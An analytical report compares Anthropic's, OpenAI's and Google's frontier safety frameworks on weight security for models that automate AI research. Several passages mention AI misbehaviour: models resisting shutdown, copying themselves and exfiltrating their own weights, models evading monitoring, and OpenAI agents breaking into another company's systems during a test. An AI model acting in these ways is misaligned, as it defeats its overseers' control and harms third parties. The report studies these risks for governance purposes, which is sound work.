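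These rules had limits. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether Anthropic had met the standard. The company could amend the policy, and a footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic wrote detailed rules for ASL-3, the next grade it expected to need, but for higher thresholds it promised only to describe the required safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached them. It never published a detailed description of ASL-4 security.

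### Version 3.0: a company plan and an industry recommendation

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, replacing AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with one threshold for models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold applies to fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because it thinks current models are probably strongest there and that faster AI progress could quickly lead to the other dangers. The test in version 3.0 was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year, the pace that had defined AI R&D-5.

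The new threshold is about as demanding as AI R&D-5 was, so the policy no longer has a threshold at the lower level of AI R&D-4, which Anthropic's models were closer to reaching. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Removing the lower threshold had little effect on security, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them for models that could help with weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for GovAI, points out that the company also dropped its promise to make an affirmative case about unintended goals at AI R&D-4, though Anthropic's new reports may contain some of the same material.

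For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do as a company and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. These are the main entries for automated AI research:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Fund ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers | Make a strong argument that theft will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if a leading state backs the thief; this would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
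| Malicious insiders | Log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats | Make a strong argument that even insiders with the most access could not use it to cause catastrophic harm |
| Models with dangerous goals | Test models' behavior and tendencies systematically | Make a strong argument that models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own |

Anthropic's own plan lists work that it will do, while its recommendation describes a result that developers should achieve. The company could complete every project in its plan and still have weights that a state can steal. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally," arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It does promise to follow the recommendations, or to match its competitors' safety, in certain situations that depend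 on what those competitors do.

Suppose Anthropic develops a model that meets the threshold, but the company's security would stop only non-state attackers. Under version 2.2, this model would have needed at least ASL-4 security. Without it, Anthropic would have had to pause, find equivalent temporary protection, or change or relax its own rules. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can continue, outside the situations that depend on competitors. It has to report the remaining risk, discuss whether its security matches the industry recommendation, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify continuing.

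The company publishes these Risk Reports every three to six months. If Anthropic relies heavily in a report on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security and other safety work. It describes these as public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to meet it.

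The security level Anthropic recommends does not fully match its stated aim, which is that stealing a model's weights should not significantly help even teams backed by the most powerful states. RAND's SL4 is not meant to stop those states' top-priority operations, and a model that dramatically accelerates AI research could easily be the target of one. In versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic warned that it might need security beyond ASL-4 at this threshold, but version 3.0 has no similar warning.

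Anthropic leaves room to adjust the required level of security, which it wants to match the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If two rival developers belonged to such a regime, neither would have to protect its weights from the other. The required level could also fall if the most capable states joined, although they would have to trust one another not to steal weights.

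The recommendation on insiders is much stricter than the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic wants developers to restrict everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", and to consider that an insider might secretly alter a model. It now thinks the whole industry should guard against insiders at this threshold, including the staff it excluded from its own standard in version 2.2.

### When progress has doubled

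In version 3.1, Anthropic replaced the test based on 2018–2024 with two others, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is whether Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is whether the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. For the second test, it must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the increase and that the trend could lead to further acceleration.

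Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the normal rate, two years of progress happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The new comparison created a problem because AI tools might be offsetting a slowdown that had other causes. Suppose that progress used to be ninefold a year and a chip shortage would now reduce it to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. One year of ninefold progress equals two years of threefold progress, so this is twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without AI, even though progress is no faster than before.

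Anthropic changed the second test in version 3.4 to exclude such a case. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In the example, that would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Further acceleration must also seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible. Anthropic said it wants to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, and admitted that this was hard to define.

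The revision makes sense for that purpose, but it works less well for deciding when weights need more protection. In the example, a thief who would otherwise progress threefold a year might also achieve ninefold with the stolen model, given enough chips and skilled staff. The model is just as valuable to that thief whether or not the whole field is accelerating. Yet the model would not reach the threshold, and the SL4 recommendation would not apply, unless it could also replace all of Anthropic's research staff.

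### Arguments for safety instead of lists of controls

Anthropic says it no longer defines future ASL Standards because lists of specific controls proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and the kinds of attacker the argument should cover. It still uses the ASL labels for protections already in place.

The company had started to move in this direction in version 2.0, when it replaced detailed requirements for ASL-3 with broader outcomes. Karnofsky defends the approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks lists of requirements are useful when people understand fairly well what should be on them, as with ASL-3, but that much less is known about how to protect more capable models. He would prefer a system like US drug approval, in which a developer chooses its own methods but must make a convincing case that the risks are low.

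This is a reasonable argument against fixing the controls too early, and RAND's experts also disagreed about fundamentals at the higher security levels. But the argument does not explain the most important change for AI research. Version 3.0 still names the attackers that Anthropic had required itself to stop, but it drops the requirement. Anthropic never published a list of controls for ASL-4, so AI R&D-5 had no list that could be too rigid.

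Karnofsky gives other reasons for dropping that obligation. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also argues that the obligation distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had reached AI R&D-5 could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached it. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

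The point about pressure is serious because a threshold offers little protection if the people who apply it have strong reasons not to find that a model has crossed it. Removing the consequences should make honest reports easier to write, but it also removes much of the company's incentive to have the security ready in time. Karnofsky replies that public goals can still motivate a company because missing them is embarrassing and can affect performance reviews. He thinks achievable goals work better than goals staff consider hopeless.

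Williams and Freund are mainly concerned about the loss of Anthropic's commitment to pause. They argue that without this commitment the company is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting high risk would alarm the public and governments less than a pause would. They are less worried than some other critics, partly because they already doubted the company would pause. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would not keep.

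They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. This is a particular problem when a policy relies on arguments, because their strength is a matter of judgment, whereas an outsider can compare a list of controls with what a company has done. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge these arguments. For now, it mostly judges its own, and requires an outside review only if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and omits information that readers would need to assess the risk. Under version 3.4, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, a power Anthropic introduced in version 3.2.

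Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy forces a company to write good reports. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and pressure the companies that write poor ones. This is more likely to work for tests of a model's abilities than for security, where much of the detail stays secret.

Williams and Freund suggest firmer promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals do, such as minimum staffing or funding for the goals in its roadmap. Anthropic previously gave a similar figure, saying it expected the ASL-3 Security Standard to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees, but left it out of version 3.0.

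## OpenAI: one list of security practices, and a halt at the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the same list of security practices for any model that reaches the High threshold in one of three risk categories. It does not use numbered security levels. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified stricter protection.

The latest version of the framework is version 2, from April 15, 2025. In it, OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and said it expected to update it again before any model reached Critical. OpenAI has not published an update, although its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model as Critical in cybersecurity. A revision is probably coming. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would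 "evolve" the framework. In late September, the company was still working on rules for large training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The three risk categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In general, a High model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

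### The two self-improvement thresholds

| Threshold | Definition | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model's impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline | Security controls that meet the High standard |
| Critical | The model can recursively improve itself, meaning fully automated AI research. Either of these is enough:<br>• a superhuman research-scientist agent<br>• a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

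Gains are measured from a fixed 2024 baseline, so a model that helps researchers only slightly more than its predecessor can still reach High if the total improvement since 2024 is large enough. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the High threshold alarming when stated so plainly.

OpenAI justifies its High threshold differently for self-improvement than for the other two categories, biology and cybersecurity. For those two, it names a harm that a High model could cause, such as more frequent terrorist attacks. For self-improvement, it describes High as a milestone at which research may be starting to accelerate. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on security, safety research and operations by then, so that it is ready for Critical. It does not specify how much progress would be significant.

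OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3. At the Critical threshold, a step of that size would take about four weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, since the company can confirm it only after the pace has lasted several months. In three months at that pace, OpenAI would have produced about three new generations. Any earlier warning has to come from the leading indicator, the superhuman research agent. OpenAI does not specify whether such an agent must outperform the best human researchers or only typical ones, or at what cost.

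The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, using test results and other evidence. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used five tests of self-improvement. In one, the model had to debug 41 real problems from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days. Astra scored 78 percent, below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The other tests covered writing efficient code for OpenAI's hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving existing open models, and machine learning competitions.

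These tests measure how well a model performs set tasks, but High is defined by the model's effect on the whole research staff, which the scores may not predict. A model might save every researcher hours a day despite failing a fifth of the hardest debugging problems. If experiments spend most of their time waiting for chips, even a model that solves all of those problems might help less.

### The same standard in all three categories

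OpenAI requires fewer protections for High self-improvement than for the other two categories:

| Category | Required at High |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal deployment |
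| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

The security controls are the same in each case, and Appendix C.3 of the framework lists them. The framework therefore requires no new protections when a model that is already High in biology or cybersecurity also reaches High in self-improvement. This would apply to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI treats as High in biology and cybersecurity. Neither has reached High in self-improvement.

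The self-improvement threshold would add security only for a model that was good at AI research but below High in both of the other categories. Such a model is unlikely because AI research and hacking both rely heavily on programming.

OpenAI could still protect a research model better than the list requires. Appendix C.3 requires it to identify the adversaries who might want access to its models and how they might get it. A government that wants to automate AI research is a different adversary from a terrorist who wants laboratory advice, so a careful analysis should lead to stronger controls for the research model. But the extra protection would come from OpenAI's own threat assessment, since the written requirements are the same.

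The absence of required safeguards against a misaligned model is also surprising, because a model that speeds up AI research does much of its work inside the company, close to the code and systems used to train its successors. OpenAI partly addresses this elsewhere in the framework. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards, for any model that is High in any category, as a potential response to models that can act for long periods without human direction.

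### The security practices in Appendix C.3

OpenAI groups its required practices under six headings:

| Group | Main practices for High models |
|---|---|
| Threat modeling and risk management | Identify external and internal threats, review them regularly, and report assessments of the controls to company leaders |
| Defense in depth | Use several overlapping barriers, such as data center security, separated networks, isolated workloads and encryption; apply "zero trust" principles, under which no user or device is trusted by default |
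| Access management | Give staff only the access their jobs require; use multifactor login and managed devices; log and review access |
| Secure development and supply chain | Analyze code, run penetration tests, have several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, and vet suppliers and software libraries |
| Operational security | Keep staff on call around the clock, patch known flaws, run simulated attacks, and encourage outsiders to report weaknesses |
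| Auditing and transparency | Have outside auditors check the controls regularly, publish summaries of the findings, and have management oversee the program |

OpenAI says its practices align with several established standards. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 is a type of audit for companies that handle customers' data. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalog of security controls from a US standards agency, and FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services. These are general standards for organizations with sensitive data, and none sets a level of protection for model weights. OpenAI says AI-specific security standards may also help, but calls them "nascent".

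Appendix C.3 does not mention a RAND level or a class of attacker. OpenAI aims to protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from a lone amateur to the top operation of a leading intelligence service. The practices don't make the intended level clear either. Two of them, multifactor login and access logs, are on RAND's list for SL1. RAND's SL3 list includes continuous penetration testing, but OpenAI requires penetration tests without specifying how often they must happen or how demanding they must be.

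OpenAI is more precise about misuse. Another part of the appendix matches each claim about its misuse safeguards with ways to test it, such as measuring the resources testers need to get past the safeguards or the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. OpenAI writes that its method for security controls is "similar", but Appendix C.3 has no matching claims or tests. A comparable test for theft would be whether a hired team with a fixed budget and several months could copy the weights.

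It is also unclear how firm the list is. OpenAI titles the whole appendix "illustrative" and warns readers not to treat the safeguards in it as definitive or comprehensive, but the list of security practices begins with "We will require". The most natural reading is that these practices are a minimum that OpenAI may add to.

### Flexible practices and the problem of checking them

OpenAI has good reasons to keep its requirements general. It wants to revise its controls as technology and threats change, and it notes that many of the techniques in the appendix need further research. It also says that it may withhold details from its public reports for safety or intellectual property reasons. A detailed public description of a company's defenses could help an attacker plan a theft.

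Events in August 2026 support the argument for flexibility. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, it began adding isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not have to amend its framework first. RAND's warning about fixed lists also supports flexibility.

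The disadvantage is that OpenAI could hardly fail to meet much of its list. For example, the list requires "multiple defensive barriers", but both the two layers that RAND asks for at SL3 and the eight at SL5 would satisfy this. OpenAI also promises to patch known flaws consistently, but sets no deadline. It says only that additional approvals "may" be required for access to High models. If someone stole the weights, OpenAI could plausibly claim that it had followed every practice.

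This objection applies to only part of the list. OpenAI would clearly break its rules if it had no outside auditor, let staff log in with only a password, or left nobody on call at night. These requirements are useful, but a company can meet all of them and still be unable to stop a capable state. In RAND's terms, OpenAI has set itself a loose benchmark but no goal.

A security requirement can leave the choice of method open and still be testable. In *Pacing model development*, OpenAI says that under the network controls for its research systems, taking over a single workload or supporting service should not by itself give an attacker access to the internet or to other internal networks. Testers could attempt this and show whether the controls fail, whatever technology OpenAI uses. OpenAI introduced the controls after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. It has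 not added this requirement to Appendix C.3.

General requirements also give more power to the people who interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can also act without its participation. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

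### The halt at Critical

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". This is much stricter than the High threshold, where development can continue as long as the required security is in place.

The rule requires OpenAI only to *specify* the protection, which it could do by writing a document. Another part of the framework partly fills this gap by requiring Critical models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them. Together, the two provisions require OpenAI to write a Critical standard and then have adequate protection in place before it continues development.

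OpenAI decides what that standard contains. The framework sets no minimum for it and does not require outside approval. The framework's Appendix C.3 covers only High models, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

If OpenAI wrote a Critical standard for self-improvement before any model reached the threshold, crossing the threshold would no longer trigger an automatic halt. Development could continue if OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient. This usefully encourages the company to prepare early, but it also means that the rule's value depends mainly on the standard that replaces the halt. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer has a comparable model without comparable safeguards.

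"Further development" also needs a definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its work and continued the rest when Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity. The definition matters even more for self-improvement, since a model that fully automates AI research is dangerous largely because it can build its successors. If OpenAI stopped training that model but kept using it to design the next one, it might comply with a narrow reading of the rule while AI research continued to accelerate.

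OpenAI has not published a Critical standard for self-improvement, but its protections for Astra give some idea of what one might include. OpenAI reports that it encrypts saved copies of the model, limits outgoing data, uses specific measures to detect and hinder weight theft, and runs an insider-risk program. However, it designed Astra's safeguards around the danger of cyberattacks, and it does not specify which attackers its weight protections should stop.

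### Changes from the 2023 version

OpenAI (2023) described the first version of the framework, a beta from December 2023, as a living document for tracking, evaluating, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks. It had "low" and "medium" risk levels as well as High and Critical. OpenAI removed the two lower levels in version 2 because they had played no part in its practical decisions. Mowshowitz regretted the change because he thought the old levels had let people ask how dangerous a Medium model was and what might change that. A model approaching High now has no separate rating.

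OpenAI also split the old category of "model autonomy" into three parts. It made self-improvement a tracked category because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to follow and impossible to reverse. The other two parts, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical thresholds.

Autonomous replication includes the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown and acquire resources. A model that can do these things might be more likely to succeed at exfiltrating its own weights, but these abilities do not trigger the High security controls on their own. OpenAI's listed response is to make autonomous replication a tracked category, which it has not yet done.

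Version 2 also changed how OpenAI evaluates its safeguards, and it now assesses each one separately. Previously, OpenAI repeated its capability tests on a model with the safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. Such tests are especially poor at measuring the risk from theft, because a model may score low only because it refuses, and a thief can train it to stop refusing.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

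OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The document serves as the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, and as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

Its security chapter is more specific about weights than Appendix C.3. OpenAI states that it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and that its access controls include approval by more than one person. It limits how quickly authorized staff can send requests through software that connects to the weights. It screens employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default.

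The chapter still does not mention a RAND level or a class of attacker. OpenAI calls its list "non-exhaustive" and again relies on ISO standards and SOC 2 audits. The framework divides capabilities into tiers, but the measures do not become stricter as models become more capable.

Those tiers are a poor match for the self-improvement thresholds. For cybersecurity and biology, the second and third tiers closely follow High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Self-improvement appears only as one possible source of "loss of control" and has no tiers of its own. The tiers for loss of control depend on how well a model performs complex projects and evades monitoring, and none mentions the speed of AI research. A model could therefore reach High in self-improvement without reaching the second tier for loss of control, for instance if it were an excellent research assistant but could not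 hide its actions.

The newer framework does cover smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework. Its threshold is a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses, rather than thousands of deaths or injuries. It also has firmer procedures. OpenAI names the entities responsible for complying with the California and EU rules and promises to publish a record of any important change within 30 days. It also promises to write a plan to correct the problem if it finds that it is not following the EU code.

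However, its risk assessments mainly cover models OpenAI has released, and cover internal models only in some cases, for risks that result from a model getting around oversight. The Preparedness Framework is broader, since it also applies to AI agents used only inside OpenAI if they substantially advance the most capable systems. A company that had automated its research might keep its best model in-house for months, and the theft of that model would then fall mainly under the voluntary framework.

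## What each framework would ask for the same model

Consider three imaginary models, each used only inside the company that developed it:

- **Model A** works like a capable mid-career research engineer for every researcher, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. AI progress speeds up, but by much less than a factor of two.
- **Model B** doubles the pace of AI progress, and further acceleration seems likely. It still needs human researchers.
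- **Model C** can do all the work of a research team, whichever team that is, at about the same cost. Progress has run at five times its 2024 pace for several months.

The table applies the current frameworks (Google's version 3.1, Anthropic's 3.4 and OpenAI's 2) only to these models' ability to do AI research. A dagger (†) marks an interpretation of wording that a company has left open.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
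|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: an engineer for every researcher | Below acceleration level 1†<br>No security level | Below the AI research threshold<br>No security level | High<br>Practices in Appendix C.3 |
| Model B: twice the pace | Acceleration level 1†<br>SL3 | Meets the threshold<br>Roughly SL4 | High†<br>Same practices as for Model A |
| Model C: automated teams, five times the pace | Automation level 1<br>SL4 | Meets the same threshold as Model B<br>Roughly SL4 | Critical<br>A stricter standard, not yet published |
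| Required or recommended? | Recommended to the whole field | Recommended to the whole industry; binding on Anthropic only in some competitive situations | Required; at Critical, development must halt until OpenAI has specified the standard |
| What lets the developer continue without it? | Judging its security adequate on other grounds, or judging that open release is worth the risk | Reporting the remaining risk and explaining why the benefits justify it | Confirming that a rival has a comparable model with weaker safeguards, and meeting three conditions |

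### Model A: only OpenAI requires anything

Model A matches OpenAI's definition of High almost word for word. Whether it meets Google's threshold depends on what counts as a "substantial" acceleration. If Model A made progress a third faster, Google could reasonably decide either way.

Model A is clearly below Anthropic's threshold, since it neither doubles the pace nor replaces the research staff. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that it might make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding protections. Model A would probably meet a different Anthropic threshold, "high-stakes sabotage opportunities"†, which covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act independently and deceive people. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such systems will not commit catastrophic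 sabotage, but it does not recommend any protection against theft at this threshold.

The differences would shrink if Model A could also help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Google would then recommend security level 2+, and Anthropic would maintain at least its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI's security requirements would stay the same. If the model could help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than past pandemics, Anthropic would recommend roughly SL4 to the industry, no matter how little the model contributed to AI research.

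### Model B: three different answers

The companies disagree most about Model B. Anthropic recommends security against the routine operations of leading intelligence services, while Google recommends security against criminal groups and insiders. OpenAI requires the same practices as it does for Model A.

The readings for Google and OpenAI are interpretations. Google no longer gives a number for acceleration, but it used a doubling as its example in version 2.0, so Model B very probably qualifies. A model that doubles the pace of progress presumably helps researchers at least as much as an engineering assistant would, but it is far from the fivefold pace associated with OpenAI's Critical threshold.

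Google recommends a lower level of security because it thinks much of the acceleration comes from a company's workflows and not from the weights alone. Anthropic makes no such allowance, but it asks for a strong safety argument, which would *likely*, though not necessarily, mean SL4. A developer could try to use Google's point in that argument, and if the argument succeeded, security below SL4 might be enough†. The developer would have to show that even a team backed by a leading state could not rebuild the workflows, which would be difficult.

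### Model C: agreement about states, with different fears

Google and Anthropic both recommend SL4 for Model C, so they agree that developers need protection against states once AI research is automated. OpenAI doesn't name an attacker, but it treats its High practices as insufficient, because it would otherwise have no reason to halt development until it had specified a stricter standard.

Google worries that a thief with enough computing power could quickly build much more powerful models. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its own staff can identify and control them, which could happen without any theft. This difference helps explain why Google responds with a security level and OpenAI with a halt. Anthropic's recommendations cover theft, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals.

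Model C's fivefold pace matters for OpenAI's rating because a model that only matched human teams at a similar cost might not count as a "superhuman" research scientist, the other route to Critical†. If so, Model C would have reached Google's automation level as soon as it could do the work, but Critical only months later.

### A common scale of speed-up

The table below compares some of the thresholds by how many times faster progress must become to reach them. It uses OpenAI's example of the step from o1 to o3 and Anthropic's example of a ninefold gain in a normal year.

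| Pace | Time for a normal year of progress | Time for a step like o1 to o3 | Gain in one year | Threshold at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 months | 20 weeks | 9-fold | None |
| "Substantially" faster | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Google's acceleration level 1 |
| 2 times | 6 months | 10 weeks | 81-fold | Anthropic's AI research threshold |
| 5 times | 2.4 months | 4 weeks | About 59,000-fold | OpenAI's Critical |

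The gap between a twofold and a fivefold speedup is large. A model that quadrupled the pace would fit four years of progress into one, a gain of about 6,600-fold in Anthropic's example. Anthropic would recommend SL4 for it. OpenAI would still rate it High and require the same practices as for Model A, unless the model also counted as a superhuman research scientist.

The companies also measure progress against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with 2024, Google with unspecified "historical rates", and Anthropic partly with the best pace before AI contributed much. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as Google's historical rate, OpenAI's factor of five would be 7.5 on Google's scale.

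### Where the scale breaks down

Two of the thresholds have no fixed place on this scale. OpenAI's High depends on how much a model helps researchers, and Google's automation level depends on whose work a model can do. Anthropic's threshold has a similar problem, because a model can also reach it if it can replace all of the company's research staff.

A model that speeds up researchers' work speeds up the whole project by less, because experiments still take time. Suppose that human work takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If a model makes the human work *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/*k*). Doubling the speed of the human work would make the project only 1.33 times as fast, and even a model that did all the human work instantly would only double the pace. A fivefold speedup would be possible only if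 waiting for experiments took up no more than a fifth of the original time.

The calculation simplifies real research, where staff can work while experiments run and a better model might choose more informative experiments. But it shows how a model could replace every researcher at Google, and so require SL4, without coming close to the fivefold pace in OpenAI's framework.

Conversely, a model that speeds up progress fivefold but cannot replace one essential team would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold after several months. Google would recommend only SL3 for this model if automation level 1 means that a model can replace every team†.

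The thresholds also differ in the cost they allow. A model that could do all the research staff's work at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's staff test, which allows up to five times, but probably not Google's, which requires costs to be approximately comparable†. OpenAI sets no cost limit for its superhuman research agent.

Public claims about AI's contribution are therefore hard to place on the scale. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its AI agents do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. If all this work were as useful as the researchers' own, total work would be four times as large, but under the simple calculation above, the pace would rise by a factor of only 1.6. The real figure could be lower if much of the agents' work would not otherwise have been worth doing, or higher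 if experiments cause less delay than the calculation assumes.

### What happens if the security is missing

Suppose each company has its own Model C, with security that would stop only criminal groups. What each company may do next depends partly on its rivals.

If a rival has a similar model with equally weak security, Google can judge its own security adequate because it matches the rival's. OpenAI can lower its requirements only after rigorously confirming that the rival has such a model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change publicly, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even then, OpenAI must keep its safeguards *more* protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

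Anthropic's recommendation does not bind it, so it needs no exemption in this situation. If it justifies continuing partly by the risks its rivals pose, Anthropic must compare its models and protections with theirs. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties make the decision more visible without making the weights harder to steal.

Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, along the lines of its industry recommendations. The promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. Under those conditions, SL4 would become close to a requirement for both Model B and Model C†. The conditions may rarely hold when several companies are close together.

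Anthropic has made a similar promise, which applies only if every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would then have to match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its work until it did. If even one of these competitors could not make a strong safety argument, the promise would not apply, but Anthropic would still have to make a significant effort to adopt any much better protection that a rival had introduced and that it could copy at similar or lower cost.

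Google makes no special promise for when its model is ahead of its rivals' models. In that case, it could not point to a similar model elsewhere, but it could still judge its security adequate on other grounds. OpenAI could not use a rival's model to justify lowering its requirements, so its requirement to halt would apply in full.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that such a halt might be short and partial. After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused some of its main training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, and on September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The GPT-6 Astra system card announced the release on September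 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

A halt for Model C could be harder to sustain. At five times the 2024 pace, four weeks is enough to produce a new generation of models, so OpenAI would lose far more progress with each month of delay than it did with Astra. Building security against states could take much longer than a month.

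## The view that these security targets are too low

Google recommends SL4 at most, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, and OpenAI has not published the standard that would apply at its Critical threshold. Some security researchers and AI safety critics think a developer close to automating AI research needs SL5. They argue that the states most able to steal such a model would also want it more than almost any other target.

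### The case for SL5

RAND meant SL4 to stop the routine operations of leading intelligence services, not their top-priority ones. The critics argue that stealing a model that automates AI research would be a top priority for these services. If they are right, SL4 is not designed to stop the operations that the developer of such a model would face.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a company approaching fully automated AI research as "a primary use case for SL5." They expect models capable of such research to make rapid, self-reinforcing progress possible, with large economic and geopolitical effects. They also cite the companies' own forecasts, which make it hard for those companies to treat the danger as remote. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself.

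*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival who steals model weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a thief needs only one file to match an investment of trillions of dollars and decades of work. If developers cannot secure that file, he wrote, "we're just building AGI for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party).

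RAND's top class of operation costs up to $1 billion, and a state might spend that much to steal a model. If such an operation has a one-in-five chance of success, it is worth the money to any state that values the model at more than $5 billion. A state that expected the model to bring years of progress would probably value it far more highly. This rough calculation leaves out the risk of discovery and retaliation, which might deter some states.

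SL4 would still keep out most attackers, including criminal groups and most routine state operations. But the few states it might not stop are also the ones best able to use a stolen model, so the remaining danger is greater than their small number suggests. This would not hold if stolen weights are worth much less to a state than the critics assume.

Google's and Anthropic's reasoning partly supports the critics. Google accepts that security for a model that automates AI research may slow innovation, so it cannot easily reject SL5 just for doing so. Anthropic aims to protect against thieves backed by a leading state, including in top-priority operations, so the critics mainly dispute its estimate that roughly SL4 would be enough.

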